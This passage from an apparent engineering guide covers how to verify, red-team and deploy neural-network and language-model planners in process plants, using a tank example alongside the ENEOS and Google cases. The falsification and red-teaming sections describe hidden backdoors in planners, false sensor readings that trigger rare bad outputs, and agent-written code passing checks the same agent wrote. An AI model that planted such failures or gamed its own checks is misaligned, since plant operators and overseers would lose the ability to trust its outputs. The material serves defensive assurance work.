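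Falsification, which uses optimisation to search for failures, finds this fault quickly. The engineer chooses a number that measures how close a run comes to failure, here the lowest level during the run minus 0.5 m, and an optimiser changes the sixteen inflow values to minimise it. Starting with an inflow of 1.0 throughout, seventeen simulator runs are enough to show that lowering any of the values lowers the final level. The optimiser then sets them all to 0.8, and the tank trips.

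A search for safety violations can include false sensor readings within chosen limits. It needs a fast simulator, because testing a realistic planner may take thousands of runs. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) approaches this problem by synthesizing proxy programs that stand in for the controller.

Searches find faults even in controllers that researchers chose as standard test problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four tools that analyse neural networks controlling simulated machines. One of them, CORA, simulates random runs and then confirms any violation with a more rigorous calculation. It found violations in 7 of its 23 cases, including one in which an aeroplane left its safe region.

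The result of a test or proof can depend on what the tester assumes about everything outside the planner. In one aircraft collision-avoidance case, the verification tool CORA proved that the aircraft stayed far enough apart if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the worst permitted acceleration, the same starting climb rate brought them too close together. Similarly, a test that uses the tank's average inflow could pass a faulty planner.

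A search that finds no failures proves little, especially if someone has hidden one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks. One set of 60 problems contains failures designed to escape standard searches. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found failures in 45. PyRAT, which came third overall, found them in 7, and CORA found none. A backdoor in a planner is also a deliberately hidden failure, and its designer can test it against the same search tools the plant uses.

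### Red-team tests

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with the owner's permission. An optimiser can change only the inputs an engineer has listed, but a red team can look for inputs the engineer left out. For example, the team might send five small setpoint changes within a few seconds or switch the planner to advisory mode.

For the tank, the team could test the entry routes the assessor has already ranked. It should test each level of access separately, since an attacker with only a technician's login can do much less than one who has the model file and a simulator. The owner also learns more by running every attack twice, once against the planner alone and once with the PLC checks in place. An attack that makes the planner order 0.5 is a failure of the planner, but not of the plant if the level rule corrects the order.

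Testers should not run these attacks on a working tank. Zhou and colleagues connect a real PLC to a simulated process, which suits this work because testers can attack the actual controller without overflowing a real tank. The test setup needs the same PLC program, permissions and network rules as the plant, or the results will not carry over.

The team should also design new attacks specifically for this planner. A standard list of attacks would have missed the weakness in Chung and Zhang's voltage controller, which withstood the type of attack it was trained on but failed against a more refined one.

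Few results on planners have been published. The wind-farm and voltage studies come closest, but their attackers were programs working in simulation, and there seems to be no public report of a red team attacking a planner in a working plant. A test that finds no weaknesses is also hard to interpret. If two people find nothing in two weeks, a better-funded team might still succeed in three.

### What a long run without failure shows

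Statistics can put a number on how rare failures are in ordinary operation. If failures occur at a steady rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ n per hour.

Suppose the owner will accept no more than 0.00001 failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Demonstrating this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years on one tank. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. An 840-hour run, the length of the trial at the ENEOS plant, can rule out only rates above about one failure in 280 hours.

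A hundred identical tanks would collect 300,000 hours in about four months, and a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would need less than two weeks. But simulated hours show only how the planner behaves in the simulator, which may have the wrong valve delay or too little sensor noise. Retraining also restarts the count, so a planner retrained every month never accumulates more than 744 hours on one tank.

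The same formula works for separate runs. Vyas and colleagues' agent with GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 of its runs without unnecessary pump commands, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of such an error is about 5% per run. The result is encouraging for a newer model, but that bound is far too high to let it operate pumps unattended.

A related method, conformal prediction, draws a region around the predicted future of the plant. Engineers compare predictions with a set of recorded or simulated runs, then widen the region until it contains a chosen share of those runs. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) applies this to a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables. The method can treat the plant as a black box, which is useful when the equations of the process are unknown. However, the guarantee is probabilistic and holds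 only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the region.

An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the inputs. Suppose a planner wrongly orders 0.5 for one in a billion histories of level readings. At 35,040 decisions a year, this error would happen by chance about once in 28,500 years, and the planner would easily meet the owner's limit. An attacker who knows one of those histories and controls the level transmitter can cause the error within two hours by sending eight false readings. More test hours do not help, because the risk under attack depends on whether the attacker can find and send a bad input, not on how rare such inputs are. A statistical bound is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary operation than a red-team test is, but weaker evidence about attacks.

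### Proving a property of one decision

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including those an attacker would pick. For the small planner, suppose the level reading is anywhere from 2.6 to 3.0 m and the engineer wants to prove that the outflow stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The simplest method follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

- h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
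- h2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- The lowest outflow is 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.04.
- The highest outflow is 1 + 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.36.

The true outflow is 1.2 for every level in this range. As the level rises, h1 and h2 rise together and always differ by 0.5. The interval method treats them as independent and combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which can never occur together. The resulting range of 1.04 to 1.36 is too wide, but it lies within 0.5 to 1.5, so the proof is valid. Because this kind of error can only widen a range, the method may fail to prove something true, but it will not prove something false unless the software has a bug.

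If the range is too wide to be useful, the tool can split the inputs and treat each part separately. Splitting the levels at 2.8 m gives an outflow of 1.12 to 1.28 in each part, which halves the excess width. The tool can also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers, and the best tools combine both methods. Between 2.6 and 3.0 m, h1 is x − 2 and h2 is x − 2.5, so x cancels out, leaving the exact answer of 1.2.

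Large networks are hard to verify because each ReLU's output can be either zero or positive, so 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most of these without checking each one, but Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

An engineer might also want to prove that the planner never lowers the outflow when the level reading rises. Another useful property is a limit on the effect of false readings. The small planner's output always lies between 1.0 and 1.2, so no false level reading can change the outflow by more than 0.2. This guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the transmitter, and the other four methods cannot provide it. It does not hold if someone replaces the model file.

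### From one decision to a whole day

The small planner can drain the tank even though every outflow it orders is within the permitted range, so a proof about one decision does not show that the tank is safe. Engineers also need to know what levels the tank can reach after many decisions. Closed-loop reachability analysis calculates this by starting from a range of levels, finding the possible outflows, working out the range of levels 15 minutes later, and repeating the process from that new range.

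For levels from 2.6 to 3.0 m and an inflow of 0.8 to 1.2, the true change in the first 15 minutes is between −0.30 and 0 m. Using interval bounds on the outflow gives a wider range, from −0.42 to +0.12 m. Each later calculation starts from the range the previous one produced, so the excess width grows.

| Time | True range of levels | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.60 to 3.00 m | 2.60 to 3.00 m |
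| 15 min | 2.30 to 3.00 m | 2.18 to 3.12 m |
| 30 min | 2.06 to 3.00 m | 1.69 to 3.40 m |
| 45 min | 1.89 to 3.00 m | 1.12 to 3.82 m |
| 60 min | 1.74 to 3.00 m | 0.43 to 4.37 m |

After an hour, the interval bounds include levels below the lower trip, so the method cannot rule out a trip that is really two hours away. The bound on single decisions fails sooner. For the levels the method considers possible at 30 minutes, it gives an outflow of 0.64 to 1.56, which extends beyond the permitted range.

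The period a proof covers matters as much as its precision. The small planner's tank takes three hours to drain, so the planner would pass an exact analysis of just the first hour.

One way to prove a property for all future time is to find a range of levels that the tank can never leave. If the fallback controller updates the outflow every 15 minutes, a tank that starts between 2.3 and 2.7 m is still in that range at the next decision, whatever the inflow. The same calculation applies to every later interval, so checking one interval is enough. This makes Simplex attractive, because only the fallback and the switch need proof. Nesti and colleagues accordingly treat neural networks as inherently untrustworthy and leave verifying them to others.

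### The 2026 competitions

Tools for checking single decisions have become quite good. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Ladner and colleagues include an old set of 186 problems about aircraft collision advice. These originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

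The table compares some problems from the two competitions. For the last four rows, the results are CORA's.

| Problem | Size | What the tool had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | One decision | All 186 settled |
| Power-flow predictor | 22 to 402 inputs, up to 680,000 parameters | One prediction | 68 of 69 settled |
| Image classifier | 138 million parameters | One classification | All 18 proved |
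| Quadrotor | 12 state variables, 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds, 50 decisions | Proved in 33 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 state variables, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds, 40 decisions | Undecided |
| Pole on a cart | 4 state variables | 10 seconds, about 500 decisions | Proved for a smaller set of starting states |
| Robot navigation | 4 state variables, 2 layers of 64 neurons | 6 seconds, 30 decisions | Proved |

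The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The image classifier is by far the largest network, but some of its problems let only a few pixels vary. The spacecraft has a third as many state variables as the quadrotor, yet CORA could neither prove nor disprove its property. Simulated spacecraft seemed stable, but the range of states CORA calculated grew without limit, as the interval bounds do on the tank, probably partly because the spacecraft could start anywhere in a square 36 metres across.

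Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For two networks of the same size in the robot-navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to prove that the ordinary one, trained on single points, avoided an obstacle and reached its goal, but only 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states. Operators who want a proof should therefore tell the supplier before training begins. They should also check ordinary performance afterwards, since other forms of robust training made some of the wind-farm controllers perform worse.

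The analysis also has to match how the planner runs. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes the network updates its output continuously. The tank's planner holds each command for 15 minutes, so a proof from immrax would apply to a different system.

### Verified controllers for power and process plants

The power-flow predictor is the closest thing to an industrial planner in either competition. It takes the demand at each point in an electricity network and predicts a solution to the optimisation problem that grid operators use to schedule generators. The tools checked whether, for every demand pattern close to a chosen one, the prediction kept generators, lines and voltages within their limits and balanced the power at each connection point. α,β-CROWN proved that any violations stayed within tolerance in 62 cases and found violations that exceeded it in 6.

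That result is useful to a power company, but it covers only one prediction at a time. The problem does not feed the prediction back into a grid to check what happens next. Its variations in demand also do not exactly match physical laws, as the proposal acknowledges. The twelve closed-loop problems concern cars, aircraft, pendulums, small robots and similar machines, and none involves a process plant or a power network.

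Today's tools can handle the example tank's planner because it reads only eight levels and needs only a small network, and the tank's equation is one line long. A planner for a distillation column might read 40 sensors with ten past values each, for a total of 400 inputs. The largest power-flow predictor has about as many, so proofs about single decisions seem plausible for the column's planner too.

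Closed-loop proofs for a column seem much harder to achieve. The planner already makes 96 decisions a day on the example tank, and a column has far more variables, with delays and changes of operating mode. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that highly precise methods scale poorly. Its method works forwards from the starting states and backwards from a target set, which on the tank could mean starting at the trip and finding which levels lead to it. Planners with internal memory are harder still to verify. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates its method on a controller with eight memory units that drives two carts joined by springs.

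*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. For six linked drones with 72 state variables, the range of positions calculated over 100 steps was on average only 1.37 times as wide as the range found by dense sampling. But the 100 steps covered two seconds, the drones were identical, and the precision depended on how the parts of the system were connected. A refinery has thousands of measurements, and its units differ from one another and exchange heat and material.

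A proof about the planner holds only while the plant behaves as the equations used in the proof assume. When nobody knows the plant's equations, engineers can fit a second neural network to the plant and analyse both networks together, as the study of the two carts does. The proof then describes the fitted network, so engineers still have to measure how far that network differs from the plant.

### Mistakes in the tools

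Verification tools have bugs too. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a failure without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool had the most such results, at 955, and the winning tool had one, on the set with hidden failures.

An engineer can easily check a reported failure by running the planner on the input. A wrong proof is harder to notice. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set about small image-recognition transformers, while another, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. No other tool found a counterexample for any of the 200, but the people who proposed the set had removed the problems in which their own search found a failure, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

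A plant can reduce this risk by running two unrelated tools. A second tool is also becoming easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded wrong answers in the main track, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools calculate with exact numbers, but the planner's computer rounds at every step, so an output proved to be just within a limit may actually fall outside it. Proving that the outflow stays below 1.49 instead of 1.5 leaves a margin for rounding error.

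### Language-model agents and the code they write

Nobody can currently verify a language-model agent in this way. Language models have billions of parameters, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled on image-recognition transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The inputs are a bigger obstacle than the size. An engineer can describe every possible level reading as a number from 0 to 5, but cannot describe every maintenance note a technician might write. There is also no exact rule for which notes the agent should treat as true. Zheng and colleagues conclude that engineers should use such models as assistants without direct control of equipment, and apply formal methods to outputs whose correctness someone can specify and check independently.

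PLC code is one such output. It is usually short, is written in a language with defined rules, and does not change after the agent has finished. A program called a model checker can explore every state that a model of the code and the tank can reach, and either confirm that a rule holds or produce a sequence of events that breaks it.

Suppose an agent writes code that applies the tank's level rule only when a new command arrives. The code compiles and passes every test in which commands arrive on time. A model checker would find a sequence in which the planner sends a command of 0.5 when the level is 3.4 m, the code correctly accepts it, and the planner then stops. At the highest inflow, the level passes 4.0 m after about 17 minutes, three minutes before the PLC switches to the fallback controller.

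Agents often need several attempts to write code that passes its checks. Kersting and Benndorf (2026) summarise earlier systems in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*. In one, feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. In another, which used GPT-4o, 68% of the code for easy tasks and 42.3% for medium ones could be verified, on a set of only 23 tasks. These models are about two years old, so current ones probably do better. A low rate mostly slows the work, since an engineer can reject code that fails. The greater danger is code that passes the wrong check. This can happen if the same agent writes both the code and the rules for checking it, so a process engineer should write the rules.

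Kersting and Benndorf used an agent to program a small machine that sorts coloured discs. The agent could not write suitable code from the list of signals and their labels alone, so the researchers also had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt moved. A compiler cannot detect a mistake about the belt's direction. They say that only a test on real hardware or an expert review can establish whether the code does its job. Their system separates advice, code, compilation and deployment, and an engineer has to start compilation and confirm deployment. They have not yet measured how much the plant information improves the code.

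Engineers can check an operating procedure in a similar way, without involving the language model, because the procedure is a fixed list of commands by the time anyone carries it out. Suppose an agent proposes to hold the tank's outflow at 0.5 for 30 minutes while a technician clears a pump, then raise it to 1.2. If the level starts at 2.5 m, it will be between 2.95 and 3.55 m after 30 minutes for any permitted inflow, and it cannot rise after that.

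The check should allow for a false level reading, since the agent may have planned from one. If the true level is up to 0.5 m higher than displayed, the tank could reach 4.05 m. The PLC's level rule would raise the outflow before then, but a procedure should be safe without it. Shortening the first step to 28 minutes keeps the level just below 4.0 m.

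## Moving from simulator to live control and deciding who approves it

A planner that passes its tests in a simulator may still have problems in a real plant, where valves may respond more slowly, the network may drop messages, and operators may distrust commands they don't understand. Plants therefore usually give a planner authority in stages. Each stage needs a written condition for leaving it, because a project that sets only dates tends to move on when the date arrives, regardless of how the planner has behaved.

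### Six stages and the way out of each

The times and thresholds below are plausible examples for the tank, and another plant would choose its own.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The planner controls a simulated tank | No trips in the scenario tests, searches and simulated attacks |
| Hardware in the loop | The real PLC and broker control a simulated tank | The PLC rejects every bad command on the test list and hands over to the fallback on time |
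| Silent running | The planner reads live data, and software logs its commands without acting on them | Engineers have explained every command that differs from the operators' by more than 0.2 |
| Advisory mode | Operators see each recommendation and decide whether to enter it | Every shift has used the planner, and operators catch most of the bad recommendations planted in drills |
| Closed loop, narrow limits | The planner writes outflows from 0.8 to 1.2 | Three months in which the level rule never had to correct it |
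| Closed loop, wider limits | The planner writes outflows from 0.5 to 1.5 | None, but written conditions send it back to an earlier stage |

Testing with the real PLC finds faults that a pure simulation misses. For example, the tank's PLC rejects any command based on readings more than two minutes old. A planner that takes three minutes to answer could perform very well in a simulator that waits for it, but the PLC would reject every command it sent.

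Silent running has a different weakness, which is that the planner's commands never affect the process. The operators keep the tank near 2.5 m, so the planner is tested only in the states that good operators produce. Few processes are simple enough to correct for this, but on the tank an engineer can work out the inflow from the recorded level and outflow, then calculate what the planner's commands would have done. If the level rose by 0.15 m in an interval while the operators held the outflow at 1.0, the inflow must have been 1.2. Had the planner set the outflow to 0.9, the level would have risen by 0.225 m. Repeating this for every interval gives the level the planner would have produced over a whole month.

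A long trial can also miss the situations that matter most. If a year's records include only 40 readings above 3.5 m, six months of advisory mode will produce about 20. The conditions should therefore list required situations as well as a number of days. These could include the highest and lowest inflow, a restart after a shutdown and a frozen transmitter. If one doesn't occur during the trial, the engineers may have to create it. For example, they could let the tank rise to 3.5 m with an operator at the valve, since even at worst-case flows the trip would still be 29 minutes away.

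The narrow limits in the fifth stage give operators more time to respond if the level rule fails. With the outflow between 0.8 and 1.2, the level can rise by at most 0.02 m a minute. At that rate, the tank takes 100 minutes to go from its normal level to the trip, instead of 57, and the horn gives 25 minutes' warning instead of 14. The drawback is that the planner can stop a rise but cannot reverse it while the inflow is 1.2, so an operator has to bring the level down.

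The conditions for returning the planner to an earlier stage are easier to agree on before anyone has become attached to it. A retrained model might have to pass its tests again and then return to silent running for a week. If the PLC's checks changed, the planner would go back to the hardware tests.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The fullest public account of these stages in a chemical plant describes ENEOS Materials' site in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the column by changing the outside temperature. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the staff had tried and failed to automate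 the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to adjust setpoints.

That failure was one reason the team chose the column. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the team did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. The team looked for a process with frequent operator actions, a clear aim, useful data and a worthwhile benefit. Choosing a process this way also keeps the list of writable commands short. But the ENEOS planner sets the two valve positions directly, unlike the example tank's planner.

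The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR Corporation. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm two years earlier, and Yokogawa had tried it on a three-tank training rig and a simulated chemical plant. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. Engineers then fed the policy past operating data and checked whether it was stable and how it responded to problems, according to Yokogawa (2022). They repeated these checks with live data and also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not easily explain the policy's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further.

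The policy then ran in advisory mode for six months, during which operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If the policy made recommendations as often as operators had been adjusting the valves, they reviewed about 17,500.

The planner took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the planner could do. The DCS alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the planner at any time and return to ordinary DCS operation, and the plant had planned in advance how to respond if it malfunctioned.

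One manager at the plant recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. None of them stopped it, but the calls suggest that some were unsure whether they were allowed to. Before closed-loop operation begins, a plant should settle in writing whether operators may stop the AI, and tell them that nobody will blame them for an unnecessary stop.

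After a maintenance shutdown, the planner ran for almost a year. Yokogawa reports that it handled outside temperature swings of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of routine production without model-related problems.

The two companies also divided the work sensibly, with JSR evaluating safety and considering what safety systems the plant needed, and Yokogawa building and maintaining the AI system. A supplier has an interest in reaching the next stage, so it should provide evidence but have no vote. For the tank, the production manager, the process safety engineer and the security assessor could each veto any move to the next stage.

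All of these accounts come from the supplier and the user. The Japanese government subsidised the original test, but no independent assessment seems to be public. The accounts also differ on which model ran when. Yokogawa's customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Its 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. They may refer to different shutdowns, but if the model changed in April, the 35-day record belongs to an earlier version.

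The reported results concern reliability. None of the accounts describes a test with false readings, poisoned records or an intruder on the planner's server, so four good years are weak evidence of how the column would perform under attack. The evidence of reliability is also limited, since four years without a fault on one column can rule out only rates of more than about one failure every 16 months.

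Yokogawa has since moved to larger installations. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes several agents using the same algorithm on a unit that removes acid gases. This is again the supplier's account. The engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's interlocks in place. The reported savings are 10 to 15% for steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% for power.

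Such planners may soon become much easier to install. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. ENEOS took a year and a half to reach 35 days of autonomous control. Companies that get the same kind of function in their next software upgrade may be tempted to skip most of the stages.

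### Cooling Google's data centres

Google went through a similar sequence earlier, with less chemical risk. In 2016, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced a system of neural networks that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators entered the settings themselves. They found the recommendations useful but said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could do it alone.

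In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that their AI system was controlling data-centre cooling directly. Every five minutes, a cloud service read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose those that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions it was not confident about. Software then checked the chosen action against limits set by operators, first in the cloud and again at the data centre, where the local control system applied its own limits. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then took over. Google confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability. Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months as more data came in.

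DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, which makes cooling equipment, on two commercial buildings that were not Google data centres. They reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments published in 2022. Former members of the DeepMind and Trane teams founded Phaidra, which sells learned control for data centres and other industrial sites.

The check at the data centre applies the same idea as the tank's level rule, and it matters more when the planner runs in the cloud. The main limitation of Google's accounts, as with the ENEOS ones, is that the company that built the system is reporting on its savings and reliability.

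### What human approval is worth

Both companies used human approval as a step toward closed-loop control. Many plants will be tempted to keep it permanently as a barrier against bad commands. Vendors encourage this. When Emerson (2026), a US automation company, introduced five AI agents for power and water plants in July, it promised that "operators always retain command".

Human approvers can catch problems that sensors don't detect. For example, an operator who knows that a technician is working on the outlet pipe can refuse a command that looks reasonable from the readings. But before counting approval as a barrier, an assessor has to estimate how often it would stop a bad command, and there are several reasons to expect it to be less effective than it appears.

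Time is one constraint on having an operator approve each command. The PLC rejects readings more than two minutes old, so the operator has less than two minutes to approve. Raising the limit to ten minutes gives the operator time to think, but the level can change by 0.35 m in those ten minutes, so the PLC would have to apply the level rule again when the operator approves the command. An operator cannot approve each command for equipment that needs a decision every few seconds.

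The operator's approval workload grows as the plant installs the planner on more tanks. With ten tanks, the same operator receives one request every 90 seconds, day and night. Requiring approval only for actions outside a normal range greatly reduces this workload, but an attacker may then try to cause damage within that range.

People also come to rely on a system that is usually right. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a highly reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the people using it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. The task is very different from control room work, but attitudes at ENEOS changed in the expected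 direction. Operators who had phoned to ask about stopping the AI later became comfortable with it, and plant staff now put its reliability at "100%". Their trust may be well earned in ordinary operation, but it is less helpful if the planner starts giving bad commands, because a person who has approved thousands of good commands has little practice at refusing one. If one recommendation in 10,000 is bad, the tank's operators will see a bad one about every 104 days, and each of the several shifts will see them less often than that.

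Drills can measure this. During advisory mode, an engineer can insert bad recommendations and set the PLC to block any that operators accept. If operators catch 18 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, so it would be rash to rely on approval to stop more than about seven bad commands in ten. Operators who know about the drills will probably also check more carefully than usual.

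**Loss of manual skill.** In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult situations while removing the everyday practice that would prepare them. For example, stopping the AI on the ENEOS column returns operators to adjusting the two valves by hand, which they used to do every 15 minutes and now seldom do. One operator also says that the AI operates both valves at the same time, which a human cannot do. Running the column by hand for one shift a month would preserve some of the skill, though it would use more steam. The example tank is less affected because its fallback controller takes over automatically.

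The most serious security weakness is that the approver and the planner often rely on the same data. If the tank's level transmitter reads 0.8 m low, the planner receives a level of 1.9 m instead of 2.7 m and recommends a low outflow. The operator sees the same 1.9 m on the screen and approves. Even a careful, well-rested operator would make this mistake, so more training would not help. Showing the SIS's own level reading beside the recommendation would help the operator catch the error, provided that reading arrives over a separate one-way link.

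AI tools can deepen that dependence. One of Emerson's new agents prioritises and summarises alarms during an alarm flood, which may well help an operator facing hundreds at once. But if the plant also asks that operator to approve an AI's commands, the operator should see the original readings as well, because a summary can leave out the alarm that would have justified a refusal.

Human approval therefore seems most useful as a temporary stage, in which approvers learn how the planner behaves and engineers learn why approvers reject its advice. A permanent approval step should count as modest protection against accidental errors and almost none against false readings that the approver also sees.

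### Building an assurance case

Before the tank moves to closed loop, the people with a veto need to see how the evidence fits together. Many industries use an assurance case for this, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists the assumptions on which each claim depends.

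For the tank, the main claim might be that the planner, which writes outflows from 0.8 to 1.2, will cause an overflow at most once in 2,000 years of ordinary operation, and that an intruder who controls the planner cannot cause one at all. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Named assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary operation, the level reaches 4.5 m at most once in ten years | Arithmetic for the level rule and fallback; hardware tests; plant records of valve and transmitter faults | Inflow never exceeds 1.2; the valve responds within two minutes |
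| The SIS fails on at most 1 demand in 200 | Reliability calculation; regular tests of its sensor, logic and valve | Nobody has altered its logic |
| An intruder who controls the planner can cause a trip at worst | Network survey; red-team test; inspection of the SIS wiring | The SIS workstation stays disconnected and its key switch stays in the run position |
| If the SIS fails, spilled liquid reaches the basin | Flow test of the overflow pipe | Someone inspects the pipe every year |

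The first two claims give the figure of 2,000 years if the failures are independent. Running the planner cannot establish the first claim, because that would take about 30 years of operating a single tank without a trip. The claim depends on the level rule, the fallback and the records of equipment faults, so the reviewer should spend more time on those than on how well the planner performed during the trial.

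Naming the assumptions makes it possible to notice when one stops being true. Suppose the upstream unit expands, and its highest flow into the tank goes from 1.2 to 1.4. The level rule would still set the outflow to 1.2 at 4.0 m, but the level in the tank would now keep rising by 0.01 m a minute. Because the planner hasn't changed, people may not think to review it. Each assumption should have a named owner, in this case whoever runs the upstream unit.

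The evidence also has to include the version it describes and the hash of the model file, so that reviewers can see which tests are obsolete after retraining. ENEOS's four years of operation could support a general claim that such planners can run reliably, but not any of the claims in the table, which concern another plant.

An assurance case can mislead people if its writers start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. People assessing a planner that has run well for four years could easily make the same mistake. It helps to give one reviewer the job of challenging the case, and to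 record each objection beside the claim it concerns.

### What standards ask for

Standards for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The example tank belongs in the second category because a conventional SIS protects it from a learned planner.

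TR 5469 also recognises that AI outside a safety function can affect one indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. A planner does this if it raises the level to the trip point once a year instead of once in ten years. Plant owners should therefore be wary of the argument that a planner needs no safety review because it performs no safety function.

TR 5469 offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, as Nemko Digital, part of a certification company, notes. National bodies can still adopt it, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

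TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. The first contains requirements, which engineers should use together with the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The second is guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, which also says that the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. These would help to close the gap between safety and security reviews, though the phrase "general considerations" suggests that they will not explain how to test for poisoned data. The third part gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A contract can require TR 5469 today,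 but should not require conformity with TS 22440 until the final text exists.

### What the law requires, and when

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, so this rule would not cover a planner like the one at Yokkaichi. A planner at a European waterworks might be covered, depending on how a court reads "safety component". The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe a planner that controls a tank of chlorine. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and are not needed for it to function, which would exclude a planner that only runs the process.

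If the planner is high-risk, the Act requires its provider to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. The people who oversee the planner should be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The organisation using the planner must assign oversight to competent people and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

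| Law | What matters for a planner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates and the other main duties | 11 December 2027 |
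| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety functions that use machine learning | 20 January 2027 |

An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, set the two AI Act dates by postponing duties that would otherwise have applied from August 2026 and August 2027. Older compliance plans will have the wrong dates, and the law changed more than the dates, so assessors should work from the current text.

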